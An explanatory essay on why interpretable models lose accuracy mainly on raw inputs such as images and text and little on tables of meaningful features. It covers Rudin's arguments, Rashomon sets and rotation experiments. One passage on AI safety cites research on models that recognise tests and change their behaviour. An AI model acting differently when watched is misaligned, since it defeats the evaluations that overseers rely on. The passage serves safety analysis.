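# Why the accuracy cost of interpretable models depends on whether inputs arrive as meaningful features

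## What interpretability costs and how the cost splits in two

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from its inputs to its predictions. A model here is a formula whose constants a computer has fitted to past examples. It might take a patient's age and blood pressure and return the chance of a stroke. Some of these formulas fit on an index card, while others have billions of constants and nobody can follow them. Because the long ones often predict better, people commonly suppose that making a model understandable makes it less accurate. How much accuracy is lost seems to depend a good deal on the kind of data that goes in.

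### Features, raw inputs and black boxes

A *feature* is a quantity that the final step of a model takes as input. People may have measured it, as with age, or a network may have computed it, as with the output of the 300th unit in its second-to-last layer. A feature is *meaningful* when a person can understand and check its values one at a time. For example, a nurse who sees an age of 70 and a blood pressure of 150 in a patient's record can check whether either number is wrong.

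*Tabular data* come in rows and named columns, with one row per patient or loan, and each column is usually a meaningful feature. *Raw input* is data whose individual entries mean little on their own. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey of the field by Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), treats the two as opposite extremes, with columns such as age, sex and number of past strokes at one end and images, sound files and text at the other. A doctor can learn nothing about a tumour from a brightness of 131 at row 40, column 212 of an image, though she may learn a great deal from the whole image.

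Text is harder to classify as raw data than pixels are, because words mean something to a reader. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, find that describing a text by the words it contains comes naturally to people. But people cannot read the form in which a language model takes in those words. The model's software cuts the text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and replaces each one with a long list of numbers, an *embedding*. Sokol and Flach group embeddings with pixel values as inputs that need translating before they can explain anything, whereas people can often understand the columns of a table as they are. Medical records are also hard to classify. Rudin and colleagues list them as an example of raw data but also recommend one kind of readable model for large collections of them. The difference, presumably, is whether somebody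 has already turned the record into columns.

A deep neural network processes its input in layers, each of which computes new quantities from those of the layer before. The features available just before the final step are the network's *representation*. The final step, which turns those features into a prediction, is the *head*. In an ordinary image classifier, the head takes a weighted sum of the features for each possible answer, which is the sort of formula statisticians routinely fit to tables. Nobody can follow how the earlier layers compute the features.

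Rudin and colleagues call a formula a *black box* if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if it is a trade secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that, judging by its documentation, people could understand the formula if the company published it. Secrecy does not make a formula predict any better, so "black box" below refers only to a model whose calculation is too complicated to follow.

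A *readable model* (also called "inherently interpretable") is one whose whole calculation a person can follow, from inputs to prediction. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) call this global interpretability. They distinguish it from local interpretability, where a person can understand the reasons for a single decision but not the model's overall logic.

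### Models that a person can read

Four types come up again and again in work on tables.

- A *sparse linear model* multiplies each of a handful of features by a weight and adds up the results.
- A *scoring system* is a sparse linear model with small whole-number weights, so that a person can work it out without a computer.
- A *small decision tree* sorts each case by a few questions with fixed answers ("Is the patient over 60?"), and every path from the top of the tree to the bottom amounts to one if-then rule.
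- An *additive model* gives each feature its own curve and sums the heights of the curves.

Rudin and colleagues reproduce a scoring system for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing stops and starts during sleep. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if it is at least 40, and minus 6 for being female. Patients who total more than 1 are referred for testing. A man of 45 with normal blood pressure and a body mass index of 31 scores 2, so he is referred. A woman of the same age with the same readings scores minus 4, so she is not. Because the points are visible, anyone who thinks 6 is too many for sex can dispute it.

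The additive model needs a formula:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here x₁ to xₚ are the features, each f is the curve for one feature, β₀ is a baseline, and E[y] is the average outcome the model predicts. The function g only sets the scale (for a yes-or-no outcome, usually the logarithm of the odds). The curves can take any shape that fits the data, so the model is much more flexible than a linear model, which is the special case where every curve is a straight line. The additive model stays readable because one can plot each curve separately. In a diabetes model, for example, one plot shows how the predicted risk changes with a patient's blood glucose two hours into a glucose test, and a doctor can compare that plot with what she knows. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features, which can be shown on a two-dimensional heat map.

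None of these types is readable at every size. Nobody can follow a tree with ten thousand leaves, even though each question in it is simple. Guidotti and colleagues observe that researchers usually measure complexity by size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules. Rudin includes size in the objective by choosing the model that minimises error plus λ times size, where λ = 0.01 means giving up one percentage point of accuracy on the training data to make the model one term smaller. How large a model can be and stay readable also depends on the reader's time, since a loan officer with an afternoon can manage more terms than a nurse in an emergency room. The best readable model is therefore always the best one under some size limit, and a tight enough limit will make any readable model look inaccurate.

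The interpretable model used in the comparison also has to be the best of its kind, which can be hard to find. Rudin and colleagues compare two decision trees on a small test problem called Monk 2. CART, a standard algorithm from 1984, builds its tree one question at a time and never revises earlier choices. Its tree has 16 leaves and classifies 69.44% of the test cases correctly. GOSDT, a newer algorithm, searches for the tree with the best balance of accuracy and size, and reaches 73.15% with 9 leaves. Anyone who took the CART tree as the limit of what a readable tree can do would overstate the accuracy lost to readability by nearly four percentage points, and would attribute a fault in the fitting to the type of model.

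### The two parts of the cost

The *interpretability cost* of a task is the error of the best readable model minus the error of the best model of any kind. This single number is easy to misread because the readable model usually differs from the other in two ways. It has a simpler head, and it works from features that people supplied, since a short formula over quantities nobody understands is not readable. Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would call an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels, and plainly no one would.

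To separate the two differences one needs a third model in between, a black box that works from the same human-supplied features as the readable model. Then:

interpretability cost = (error of the best readable head on human features − error of the best unrestricted model on the same features) + (error of that unrestricted model − error of the best model on the raw input)

The first bracket is the *head cost*, the accuracy lost by requiring a readable final step. The second is the *feature cost*, the accuracy lost by using what people measured instead of the raw input. The middle model appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels and the two parts always add up to the total cost. The split and its names are not standard in the field, but they are useful here because published comparisons often measure one part and then draw conclusions about the other.

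In an example with invented numbers, a clinic wants to tell dangerous skin spots from harmless ones. It has photographs, and a dermatologist has recorded a dozen named measurements for each photograph, such as diameter and number of colours.

| Model | Input | Error (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | Named measurements | 25% |
| Black box | The same measurements | 24% |
| Deep network | The photographs | 10% |

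The interpretability cost is 15 points, of which 1 is head cost and 14 are feature cost. A better readable model on these measurements could recover at most 1 point, because the other 14 were lost when the dermatologist reduced each photograph to a dozen numbers. Someone who saw only the top and bottom rows would attribute all 15 points to readability and might try to recover them by designing a better readable model.

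In principle the head cost cannot be negative, because unrestricted models include the readable ones. In practice it sometimes is, because a flexible model can overfit a small dataset and then do worse on new cases. The feature cost can be negative even in principle, because the human-supplied features may include information missing from the photograph, such as the patient's age.

When a table's columns are the rawest data available, the feature cost is zero by definition. But the columns are often derived from rawer data. A column that reads "abnormal heart rhythm: yes", for example, began as an electrical trace, and a study that starts from the finished table cannot measure how much accuracy the trace would have added.

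The claim under study is that the head cost is small, and that the feature cost is near zero for tables and large for raw inputs. Rudin argues that the head cost is small under much the same condition, that the data have naturally meaningful features. Either half of the claim could be false while the other is true. Black boxes might beat readable models on ordinary tables by a margin that matters. Even one extra percentage point of error in a screening programme for a million people means ten thousand more wrong results. Or people might be able to name good enough features for images and text, which would shrink the feature cost there.

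One plan for AI safety assumes that interpretability has a negligible accuracy cost. Tests are weak evidence of what a model will do later, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe models that recognise a test and change their behaviour. One remedy is to deploy only models that people can inspect. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose to let neural networks discover algorithms, have AI tools convert these into ordinary code with a mathematical proof of safety, and run the code instead of the network. This requirement differs slightly from readability, because code with a proof can still be too long to read. They write that "we shouldn't expect to suffer a performance hit", because networks excel at learning but have no special advantage once the learning is over. The plan therefore assumes that the cost is close to zero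 even for text and images, where it looks largest. OpenAI's flagship model takes both as inputs, with room for 922,000 tokens, according to its developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*. The early evidence from tokens is not encouraging. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the connections to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. The parts of the network that carried out simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same prediction error, but tracing one by hand still took about a day. For a model of a given size, removing more connections made its predictions worse. Larger models reduced this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues think that models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

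There are three main views on whether interpretable models lose accuracy and why. Rudin and colleagues hold that there need be no loss of accuracy, on tables or on images, if people work to build good interpretable models. Others think the loss is real for raw inputs and comes from having to learn the features that nobody supplied. Critics of hybrid models, which put an interpretable head on features that a network computes, object that such models only move the opacity from the head into the features.

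## The view that interpretability need not cost accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since at least 2018 that using an interpretable model reduces accuracy much less often than people think. Her favourite example of the opposite belief is a graph in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. DARPA, the US military's research agency, included it in the announcement of its programme on explainable AI. Rudin points out that neither axis has units and that the curve isn't based on data.

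### What the claim covers

In the 2019 journal version of *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but she limits the claim to structured data with "naturally meaningful features". She writes that once such data has been preprocessed, deep networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) or a short list of rules. She allows for exceptions, and preprocessing can involve a lot of work, such as merging records or grouping ages into bands. Because both kinds of model work from the same table, her claim is about the head cost. It fits the comparison in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), where an additive model had the best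 average rank, though its curves took 3,273 stored values.

Rudin's earlier workshop paper, *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), is more direct about the exceptions, which are image processing, speech and some language tasks. Images differ, she writes, because the algorithm "must create a latent representation to act as features for learning". This is close to her critics' explanation of why readable models do badly on raw input. The journal version drops the sentence, but she still writes in an appendix that the choice of algorithm affects performance on pixels and sound files.

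Between the two versions she also became more confident about images. In 2018 she wrote that it "may be possible" to build some interpretability into an image network without losing accuracy, and in 2019 that it is possible. But she became slightly more cautious about her main evidence, a type of network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. In 2018 she wrote that these networks were as accurate as the black boxes they came from, and in 2019 that they were "approximately" as accurate.

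By 2021 the claim covered both tables and raw data. Rudin and colleagues write that logistic regression is often hard to beat on tables, where neural networks generally have no advantage. They accept that neural networks currently lead on raw data, but hold that interpretable ones lose no accuracy there, even on the hardest image benchmarks. They apply this to a familiar thought experiment in which a patient must choose between an accurate robot surgeon that nobody understands and a less accurate human one. They argue that an interpretable robot surgeon would remove the dilemma, and they see no reason to expect it to be worse than the black box.

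But "interpretable" means something different for tables than for images in this claim. For tables, Rudin and colleagues prefer readable models, which they call fully interpretable. For images, they ask only that a model obey some constraint that makes it easier to understand, and they say that the definition changes with the data. A network that matches a bird's wing to a wing in a training picture and adds up the similarity scores is easier to understand than one that does not, but nobody can follow how it computed the similarity. Such networks are not readable models, so even if they lose no accuracy, requiring readable models for images could still reduce accuracy a lot.

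### Reading the model to repair the data

Most published comparisons train several algorithms on a fixed dataset and report the scores. An analyst working on a real problem instead repeats a cycle of cleaning the data, fitting a model, examining what it has learned, and fixing whatever looks wrong. Rudin argues that this process works better when people can understand the model, so comparisons on fixed datasets understate the accuracy that interpretable models eventually reach.

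Her main example comes from New York City, where she began working on power-grid maintenance in 2007, predicting which manholes would catch fire or explode. The records included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers, accounts of electrical cables going back to the nineteenth century, and reports from a new inspection programme. Rudin reports that the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the dataset. Rudin (2025) adds in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that complicated methods never improved on logistic regression. The power engineers could understand the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team find mistakes in the dataset and false assumptions about how the data had been produced. Fixing these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models the team found were sparse ones whose features had taken several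 rounds to build. Rudin gives no figure for the improvement, so we can't tell how far it exceeded the 1% difference between algorithms.

But the improvement came from better data, which a black box can use too. Repairing the data improves the human-supplied features for every model that uses them, so it lowers the feature cost but doesn't show how large the head cost is. Someone who cared only about accuracy could inspect a simple model during development and switch to a black box at the end. Rudin would presumably reply that the sparse models were still the best at the end of the New York project. That is evidence of a low head cost, but it comes from a single project with very noisy records.

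The loop also depends on features that a person can repair. If a model treated the oldest cables as the safest, an engineer could ask whether somebody had entered the dates wrongly. She could not ask anything similar about the brightness of one pixel. People can sometimes make coarser repairs to raw data. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that used the word "portable" in the images, which reveals the type of X-ray machine but nothing about the patient's lungs. Somebody could blank out that word, but only because it was already a meaningful feature, unlike most of what a network uses in an X-ray.

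Rudin has another reason to distrust comparisons on fixed datasets. Journals often reject papers that report small gains, so researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. She notes that tuning an algorithm can change its score more than switching to a different one. This complaint is fair, but it applies equally to researchers who publish interpretable models and would like to report that they are as accurate as the alternatives.

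### Why many good models make a simple one likely

Rudin uses an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman to account for why so many algorithms reach similar accuracy on the same table, which better data can't explain. Breiman noticed in 2001 that many different models often fit a dataset about equally well. He called this the *Rashomon effect*, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

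Breiman believed that accurate models generally had to be complicated. Rudin answers that he was probably thinking of only two kinds of simple model, linear models and CART trees, and that both are weaker than they need to be. An additive model, unlike a linear one, can capture how the risk of committing another crime falls with age and then levels off. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, also disagreed with Breiman. He wrote that every model he fitted with between 27 and 36 features did equally well on test cases, and that his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception.

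The *Rashomon set* makes the idea of many good models precise:

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

F is a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is a tolerance. With θ = 0.01, the set contains every model whose error is within one percentage point of the lowest. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of models in F that belong to the set.

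Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, work out when such a set must contain a simple model. If F has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good, a random sample of 526 models will include a good one with a probability of at least 99%. If only 0.1% are good, the sample has to contain 5,156 models. So if the simple models are spread through F roughly like a random sample, a few hundred of them may be enough to include a good one.

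The three authors admit that simple models are not chosen at random, so they prove a second version of the result that replaces the random sample with two conditions. Every complicated model must have a simple model close to it, and small changes to a model must cause only small changes in its error. Under those conditions, a large enough cluster of good models has to contain a simple one. For example, suppose a wavy curve relates blood pressure to the risk of a stroke. If all the curves near it fit the data about as well, one of them is probably a simple function with three steps, which a doctor could use instead.

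Semenova and colleagues fitted decision trees of increasing depth or polynomials of increasing degree to 52 public datasets and found the same pattern in all of them. At first, allowing larger models lowered the best training error. Beyond a certain size, the error hardly changed and the Rashomon ratio shrank, which means that most of the newly allowed models were bad. The size at which this shift occurred was often a good choice for predicting new cases. When the ratio was large, different algorithms tended to perform similarly, and accurate simple models existed. The researchers advise running several standard algorithms first and looking for a readable model if they tie. A tie only suggests that an accurate one exists, since algorithms also tie when they all miss the same thing.

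In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute the set's often large size to noise in the outcome, meaning that the features don't fully determine what happens. For example, of two people who leave prison with identical records, one may find a job and the other may not.

Noise makes it harder to measure a model's accuracy. On 1,000 cases, the measured error will typically be off by about 0.4 percentage points if the true error is 2%, and by about 1.5 points if it is 35%. With more noise, a model's score on the training data also becomes a poor guide to its score on new cases, especially if the model is flexible enough to fit chance patterns in the data. An analyst who checks her models on held-out cases will notice this and move to a simpler class. A larger share of the models in that class is good, so by the earlier argument an even simpler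 model may do just as well.

The evidence for these steps is reasonable. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to the outcomes in four real datasets, the gap between training error and held-out error grew, and the standard procedure for choosing a tree's depth produced shallower trees. In 19 datasets, simpler model classes had larger Rashomon ratios. But the formula they use to bound the gap between training error and true error divides by the number of cases, so noise gives an analyst much less reason to prefer a simple model with ten million cases than with a thousand.

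The larger difficulty is that the argument covers only functions of features that somebody has already chosen. Image networks trained from different random starting points tend to reach similar accuracy with very different weights, so there are many good models for images too. But none of them is close to a short formula over pixels, and the argument works only if every complicated model has a simple one near it. One might find a simple head close to the network's own head, but it would use features that the network computed. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect a low head cost but no reason to expect a low feature cost. Even on tables, it makes an accurate simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, think that most real tables have large Rashomon sets but note that one can easily construct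 cases where the set is tiny.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example is a model that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years of release:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
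- In all other cases, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found this rule in less than a minute, using data from Broward County, Florida. CORELS searches for the rule list with the best balance of error and length, and it can prove that no other list does better on that measure. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin reports that the rule and COMPAS are equally accurate on the same data, with similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests, though she doesn't give the percentages. The long COMPAS questionnaire also creates more chances for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

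This result reflects badly on COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is apparently a black box only because it is secret, so the comparison is between two fairly simple formulas. A better test would compare the rule list with the most accurate model that anyone can train on the same records. For that kind of comparison, Rudin cites two studies, one of them her own with Zeng and Ustun, in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones were about equally accurate across many definitions of reoffending.

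Even that tie may not carry over to other tasks, because reoffending is hard to predict. Rudin shows a scoring system for arrest within three years of release. A person gets one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least five, one for any prior arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or older. A score of 0 corresponds to a 27% risk of arrest, a score of 1 to 50% and a score of 2 to 73%, so predictions for people with a score of 1 are no better than a coin toss. If arrest depends mostly on things that nobody recorded, such as whether the person finds work, then every model will be only modestly accurate and a simple one can easily match the others. A simple model may not match the best one on a task where some model is right 99% of the time.

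Based on cases like this one, Rudin proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. Either rule would put pressure on the sellers of recidivism scores, but would still allow a black box used on scans or text if no interpretable model could match it.

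### From meaningful features to noise

In her 2025 article, Rudin now distinguishes mainly between noisy problems and non-noisy ones, where the input determines the answer. If a photograph contains a chair, she writes, it always contains a chair. She puts computer vision and language in the non-noisy group and accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate both. On noisy problems, she argues, those networks have made no difference and cannot make any, because of the Rashomon effect.

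The 2019 and 2025 conditions agree about most familiar examples, since tables about people are usually noisy and photographs of chairs are not. They disagree about others, such as a table of chess endgames in which each column gives the position of a piece and the outcome is whether White wins with perfect play. The columns are meaningful and there is no noise. Under the 2019 condition, we would expect a short list of rules to do about as well as a network, but under the 2025 condition we would have no particular reason to expect this. The conditions also disagree about photographs of the retina used to predict who will have a heart attack within five years, because the outcome is very noisy but no short formula over pixels could even locate the blood vessels.

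Language doesn't fit the new division neatly. Sorting reviews into positive and negative may involve little noise, but language models train by predicting the next token, which is very noisy because many words could follow a phrase like "The patient was given". Large networks still perform best at this task.

Rudin also requires that simple functions be able to represent the complicated ones well enough, which depends on the features. A short formula over age and prior offences can come close to a complicated one, but a short formula over pixels cannot come close to an image network. Noise is therefore a further reason why readable models do well on tables of meaningful features, but it isn't enough without those features.

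In public she still makes the broader claim. INFORMS (2026), a professional society for analytics, reports that in her keynote at its April conference she called the trade-off unnecessary and often wrong, because many real problems have many equally good models. In an interview with the media outlet Gulan (2026), she said there is no evidence for a trade-off in high-stakes settings and listed mammography among the applications where interpretable models do as well as black boxes or better. Mammograms are images, so any model that reads them directly must compute its features from pixels. Her claim holds there only in the looser sense of "interpretable" that she and her colleagues use for images.

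## The view that the cost comes from having to learn the features

The usual explanation is that interpretable models lose accuracy on mammograms and other raw inputs almost entirely because the features have to be learned. A table already contains meaningful features because people measured and named them. With pixels or sound samples, the model has to compute the features first, and nobody knows how to write that computation in a form a person can follow. On this view, a simple final step works as well on images as on tables once the right features exist. Ordinary image classifiers also end in a weighted sum.

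### Four pixels in a ring

In a simple example, each picture has four pixels arranged in a square and numbered 1 to 4 in order around it. Two of the pixels are bright. In class A the bright pixels are next to each other, and in class B they are opposite. The two classes are equally common, and within each class every picture is equally likely.

| Bright pixels | Class | Share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|
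| 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 1 | A | 12.5% each |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 4 | B | 25% each |

Pixel 1 is bright in two of the four class A pictures and one of the two class B pictures, or half of each class. The same is true of the other three pixels. Knowing the brightness of any single pixel therefore doesn't help in guessing the class.

Since a pixel here is either bright or dark, its curve in an additive model comes down to one weight, which the model adds when the pixel is bright. A picture's score is then the sum of two weights. Suppose the model answers B whenever the score is above some threshold. The scores of the two class B pictures add up to the total of all four weights. So do the scores of 1-2 and 3-4, and so do those of 2-3 and 4-1. If the model gets both class B pictures right, the total must be more than twice the threshold. But then at least one picture in each of those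 two class A pairs is also above the threshold, and the model gets at least 25% of cases wrong. If it gets a class B picture wrong instead, that picture alone accounts for 25%. So no additive model on the pixels is right more than 75% of the time. (Answering B below the threshold leads to the same limit.)

Weights of 1 on pixels 1 and 3 and 0 on the others reach 75% accuracy, but the standard way of fitting a logistic regression wouldn't find them. No pixel is brighter in one class than in the other, so the best fit sets every weight to zero, and the model does no better than chance.

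The single feature "the bright pixels touch", meaning that they share a side, is always right, and any head can use it.

Some readable models can also solve this puzzle from the pixels. A decision tree can check whether pixels 1 and 3 match, since they are both bright or both dark in class B and differ in class A. An additive model can solve it with two extra terms, one for each pair of opposite pixels. Real images are harder for these models because they involve so many *interactions* like this, where the effect of one pixel depends on another.

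### How the interactions multiply

Suppose the ring can appear anywhere in an otherwise dark picture of 100 by 100 pixels. It has 99 × 99 = 9,801 possible positions with two diagonals each, so the additive model needs 19,602 pair terms, too many for anyone to check one by one. A person can describe them all in a sentence, but only by using the idea of diagonal neighbours, which is not one of the inputs. A *convolutional network*, the classic design for images, applies the same small detector at every position, so it has to learn the diagonal only once.

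Changes of scale make the list longer. If each bright spot can be a square between 1 and 10 pixels wide, the old terms fail, because any spot at least two pixels wide contains bright diagonal neighbours. A new list of the class B patterns would need 162,660 entries, two for each of the 81,330 combinations of position and size.

Real objects also have parts that vary separately. Suppose a face has three parts, and each can appear in 1,000 versions that differ in position, size and lighting. A flat list of whole faces would have a billion entries. A layered network could use 3,000 detectors for the parts and a short rule that combines them. The rule might well be readable, but its inputs would be features computed by the detectors. Language has the same structure, as when "not" reverses the meaning of a word several words later.

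A given task could still have a short formula over pixels, as a task that depended only on the picture's average brightness would. The argument is that recognising objects, words or tumours rarely has one.

### What "meaningful" can mean in mathematics

One can try to say what is special about the columns of a table without mentioning people. If age and blood pressure are put on a common scale, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new columns, (age + pressure)/√2 and (pressure − age)/√2. The rotation loses no information, since it can be reversed, and it leaves the distance between any two patients unchanged. But a nurse could no longer check either number against the patient, and answering "Is the patient over 60?" would now require both columns.

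Some learning algorithms are indifferent to such a change. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls an algorithm L *rotationally invariant* if, for every training set S, rotation M and new case x,

L[S](x) = L[MS](Mx)

For some learning methods, mixing the columns of the training data and of the new case in the same way never changes the prediction. Standard neural networks, in which every unit of the first layer takes in all the columns, have this property if their random starting weights favour no direction. Decision trees do not, because each split in a tree uses only one column.

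Rotating the data doesn't change the predictions of logistic regression if an L2 penalty keeps its weights small, but it can change them if the penalty is L1. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, and an L1 penalty adds up their absolute values. For a rule that gives one column a weight of 1 and the others 0, both penalties are 1. If the data is rotated so that the same rule is spread over 100 columns with a weight of 0.1 on each, the L2 penalty is 100 × 0.01, which is still 1, but the L1 penalty rises to 10. Fitting with an L1 penalty therefore favours rules that use few of the columns as given.

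Ng proved that this difference can matter a great deal when most columns are irrelevant. If a good rule needs only a few of n columns, L1-regularised logistic regression can learn it from a number of examples that grows with log n. But for any rotationally invariant algorithm, there is a problem that takes at least on the order of n examples, even though the answer depends only on whether one column exceeds a threshold. This is because such an algorithm can learn a rule about one column no more easily than a rule about some mixture of all n, and learning the mixture takes about n examples. Going from a thousand columns to a million therefore roughly doubles the number of examples needed in the first case and multiplies it by a thousand in the second.

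He also ran an experiment with 100 examples, one relevant column and up to 1,000 columns in all. The error stayed very low throughout with the L1 penalty, but with the L2 penalty it quickly approached 50%, the same as guessing.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that ordinary tables are this hard. Without noise, the handicap can also disappear once there are as many examples as columns, because plain linear regression then finds the relevant column exactly. Warmuth (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, shows that with noise, rotationally invariant algorithms do worse than simple alternatives even when there are more examples than columns. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) extends the result to yes-or-no outcomes that depend partly on chance, such as whether someone is arrested.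 Its proof doesn't cover inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, as the columns of real tables do, but the gap persisted in experiments with such inputs.

Rotational invariance does not separate readable models from black boxes. Unpenalized logistic regression is readable and invariant, while a collection of a thousand trees is neither. But scoring systems, rule lists and small trees rely on a few columns being enough, so rotating the inputs would ruin them.

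### Rotating real tables

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, tested whether real tables have special columns in this sense. For the rotation test, they used the 15 classification tables in their 45-dataset benchmark that have only numerical columns. They capped the training data at 10,000 rows, gave every column a bell-shaped distribution, and applied random rotations. The models included large collections of decision trees and two neural networks. One was a ResNet, which is close to a standard network and rotationally invariant. The other was a transformer that first processes each column separately.

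On the original tables, the trees were the most accurate, followed by the transformer and then the ResNet. Rotating the data reversed this order. The ResNet's accuracy stayed the same, as the theory predicts, while the other two became less accurate. Since a rotation destroys no information, the trees' lead must have depended on the columns that people had chosen.

A second set of experiments links this to Ng's theorem. Grinsztajn and colleagues found that removing the less important half of the columns hardly affected the accuracy of boosted trees (trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones), so a typical table has many columns that add little. Adding columns of pure noise widened the trees' lead over the ResNet, and removing unimportant columns narrowed it. When the researchers dropped the unimportant half before rotating the data, the rotation lowered accuracy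 less.

Useless columns explain only part of the trees' lead. The same researchers found that the networks had trouble with outcomes that change abruptly as a column's value changes. On a table of electricity prices, a collection of trees with default settings was right 85% of the time, compared with 80% for a standard network, and the trees had learned irregular jumps along the date column. Rotating the data also turns a clean jump in one column into a slanted boundary across many, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase of small steps. This probably caused part of the trees' loss of accuracy under rotation.

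These were 2022 models with at most 10,000 training rows, and the ranking on ordinary tables has changed since. Later checks agree on the direction of the effect:

- *ExcelFormer* (2023) repeated the test on numerical tables with fewer than 300 rows. Tree models lost the most and two transformers lost less.
- Finke, Hein and colleagues (2023), in *Back to the Roots*, looked for rare events in simulated particle collisions, using four quantities that physicists had designed. Five added columns of noise badly hurt a neural network, while boosted trees still beat chance with fifty. With three noise columns and a rotation, the trees did no better than chance and the network stayed above it.
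- Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, rotated tables for a *tabular foundation model*, a network trained in advance on other tables that then predicts from a new table's labelled rows without further training. Boosted trees lost the most accuracy, a standard network lost none and TabPFN lost a little.

The TabPFN result complicates this account because it suggests that a model can lead on tables while depending only slightly on the original columns. The network, trained on about nine million artificial tables, outperformed boosted trees on 18 small numerical datasets. But it was less robust than boosted trees to useless columns, which Hollmann and colleagues attribute to its being nearly rotationally invariant. They tested only the first version, and nobody seems to have published the same test for the versions in use in 2026.

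Rotation can even help when a network has computed the features. *RoFE* (Qiao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned images and texts into embeddings, compressed them, and gave them to four tabular foundation models, including a recent TabPFN. With 10 to 100 labelled examples per class, randomly rotating the compressed embeddings before this last step raised AUROC by roughly 1 to 3 points. AUROC is the percentage of times that a model ranks a random case of a class above a random case outside it, so guessing scores 50. The table's own columns were left unrotated.

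The gain from rotation comes largely from a technical fault, so it doesn't quite show that computed features have no special columns worth preserving. These models rescale every column to the same spread, which amplifies the columns that hold mostly noise, and a rotation distributes that noise evenly. With one of the models, the gain vanished when all the training data were available.

### Unlimited data and scarce data

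The view that features are what matters seems to imply that a model given good human-designed features could beat a network working on pixels. The result depends on how much data there is.

Write X for the raw input and φ(X) for features that someone computes from it. Then

lowest possible error using φ(X) ≥ lowest possible error using X

Any rule that uses the features φ(X) can also be written as a rule that uses the raw input X, by computing φ first. So with unlimited data and a learner that can represent any rule, computed features can at best match the raw input, and they do worse if φ discards relevant information. This holds even if φ is computed by a dermatologist who looks at a photograph and writes down the diameter of a spot. Her training is part of φ, and with enough examples a learner could in principle find an equally good rule. The limit does not apply to facts that aren't in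 the photograph.

With limited data, some of a model's error also comes from what it has not yet learned, and good features can reduce that part a lot. The version of the puzzle where the ring can appear anywhere in a dark image of 100 by 100 pixels has 39,402 possible pictures. A learner that treated each picture as unrelated to the others would have to see nearly all of them. A learner given the feature "the bright pixels touch" would need one example of each class. A convolutional network would need a number in between, since it uses the same detector everywhere in the image but still has to learn it.

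This is the same kind of saving as in Ng's theorem, where knowing that the original columns are the right ones saves a number of examples proportional to n. A smaller finding by Grinsztajn and colleagues also fits. When they raised the limit on training rows from 10,000 to 50,000, the gap between trees and networks shrank in most cases, though few of their tables were large enough for this test.

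Experiments by Qiao and colleagues give a rough idea of how this works with images and text, because each example also came with a few table columns. With one common text encoder, adding the columns raised the score by 7.9 points with 10 labelled examples per class and by 5.5 points with all the data. With a common image encoder, the gains were 5.1 and 4.3 points. These human features helped more when examples were scarce, as the argument predicts, but most of their value remained with all the data. Presumably many of the columns hold facts that are missing from the image or text. The full datasets were also far from unlimited, with about 12,000 rows at most.

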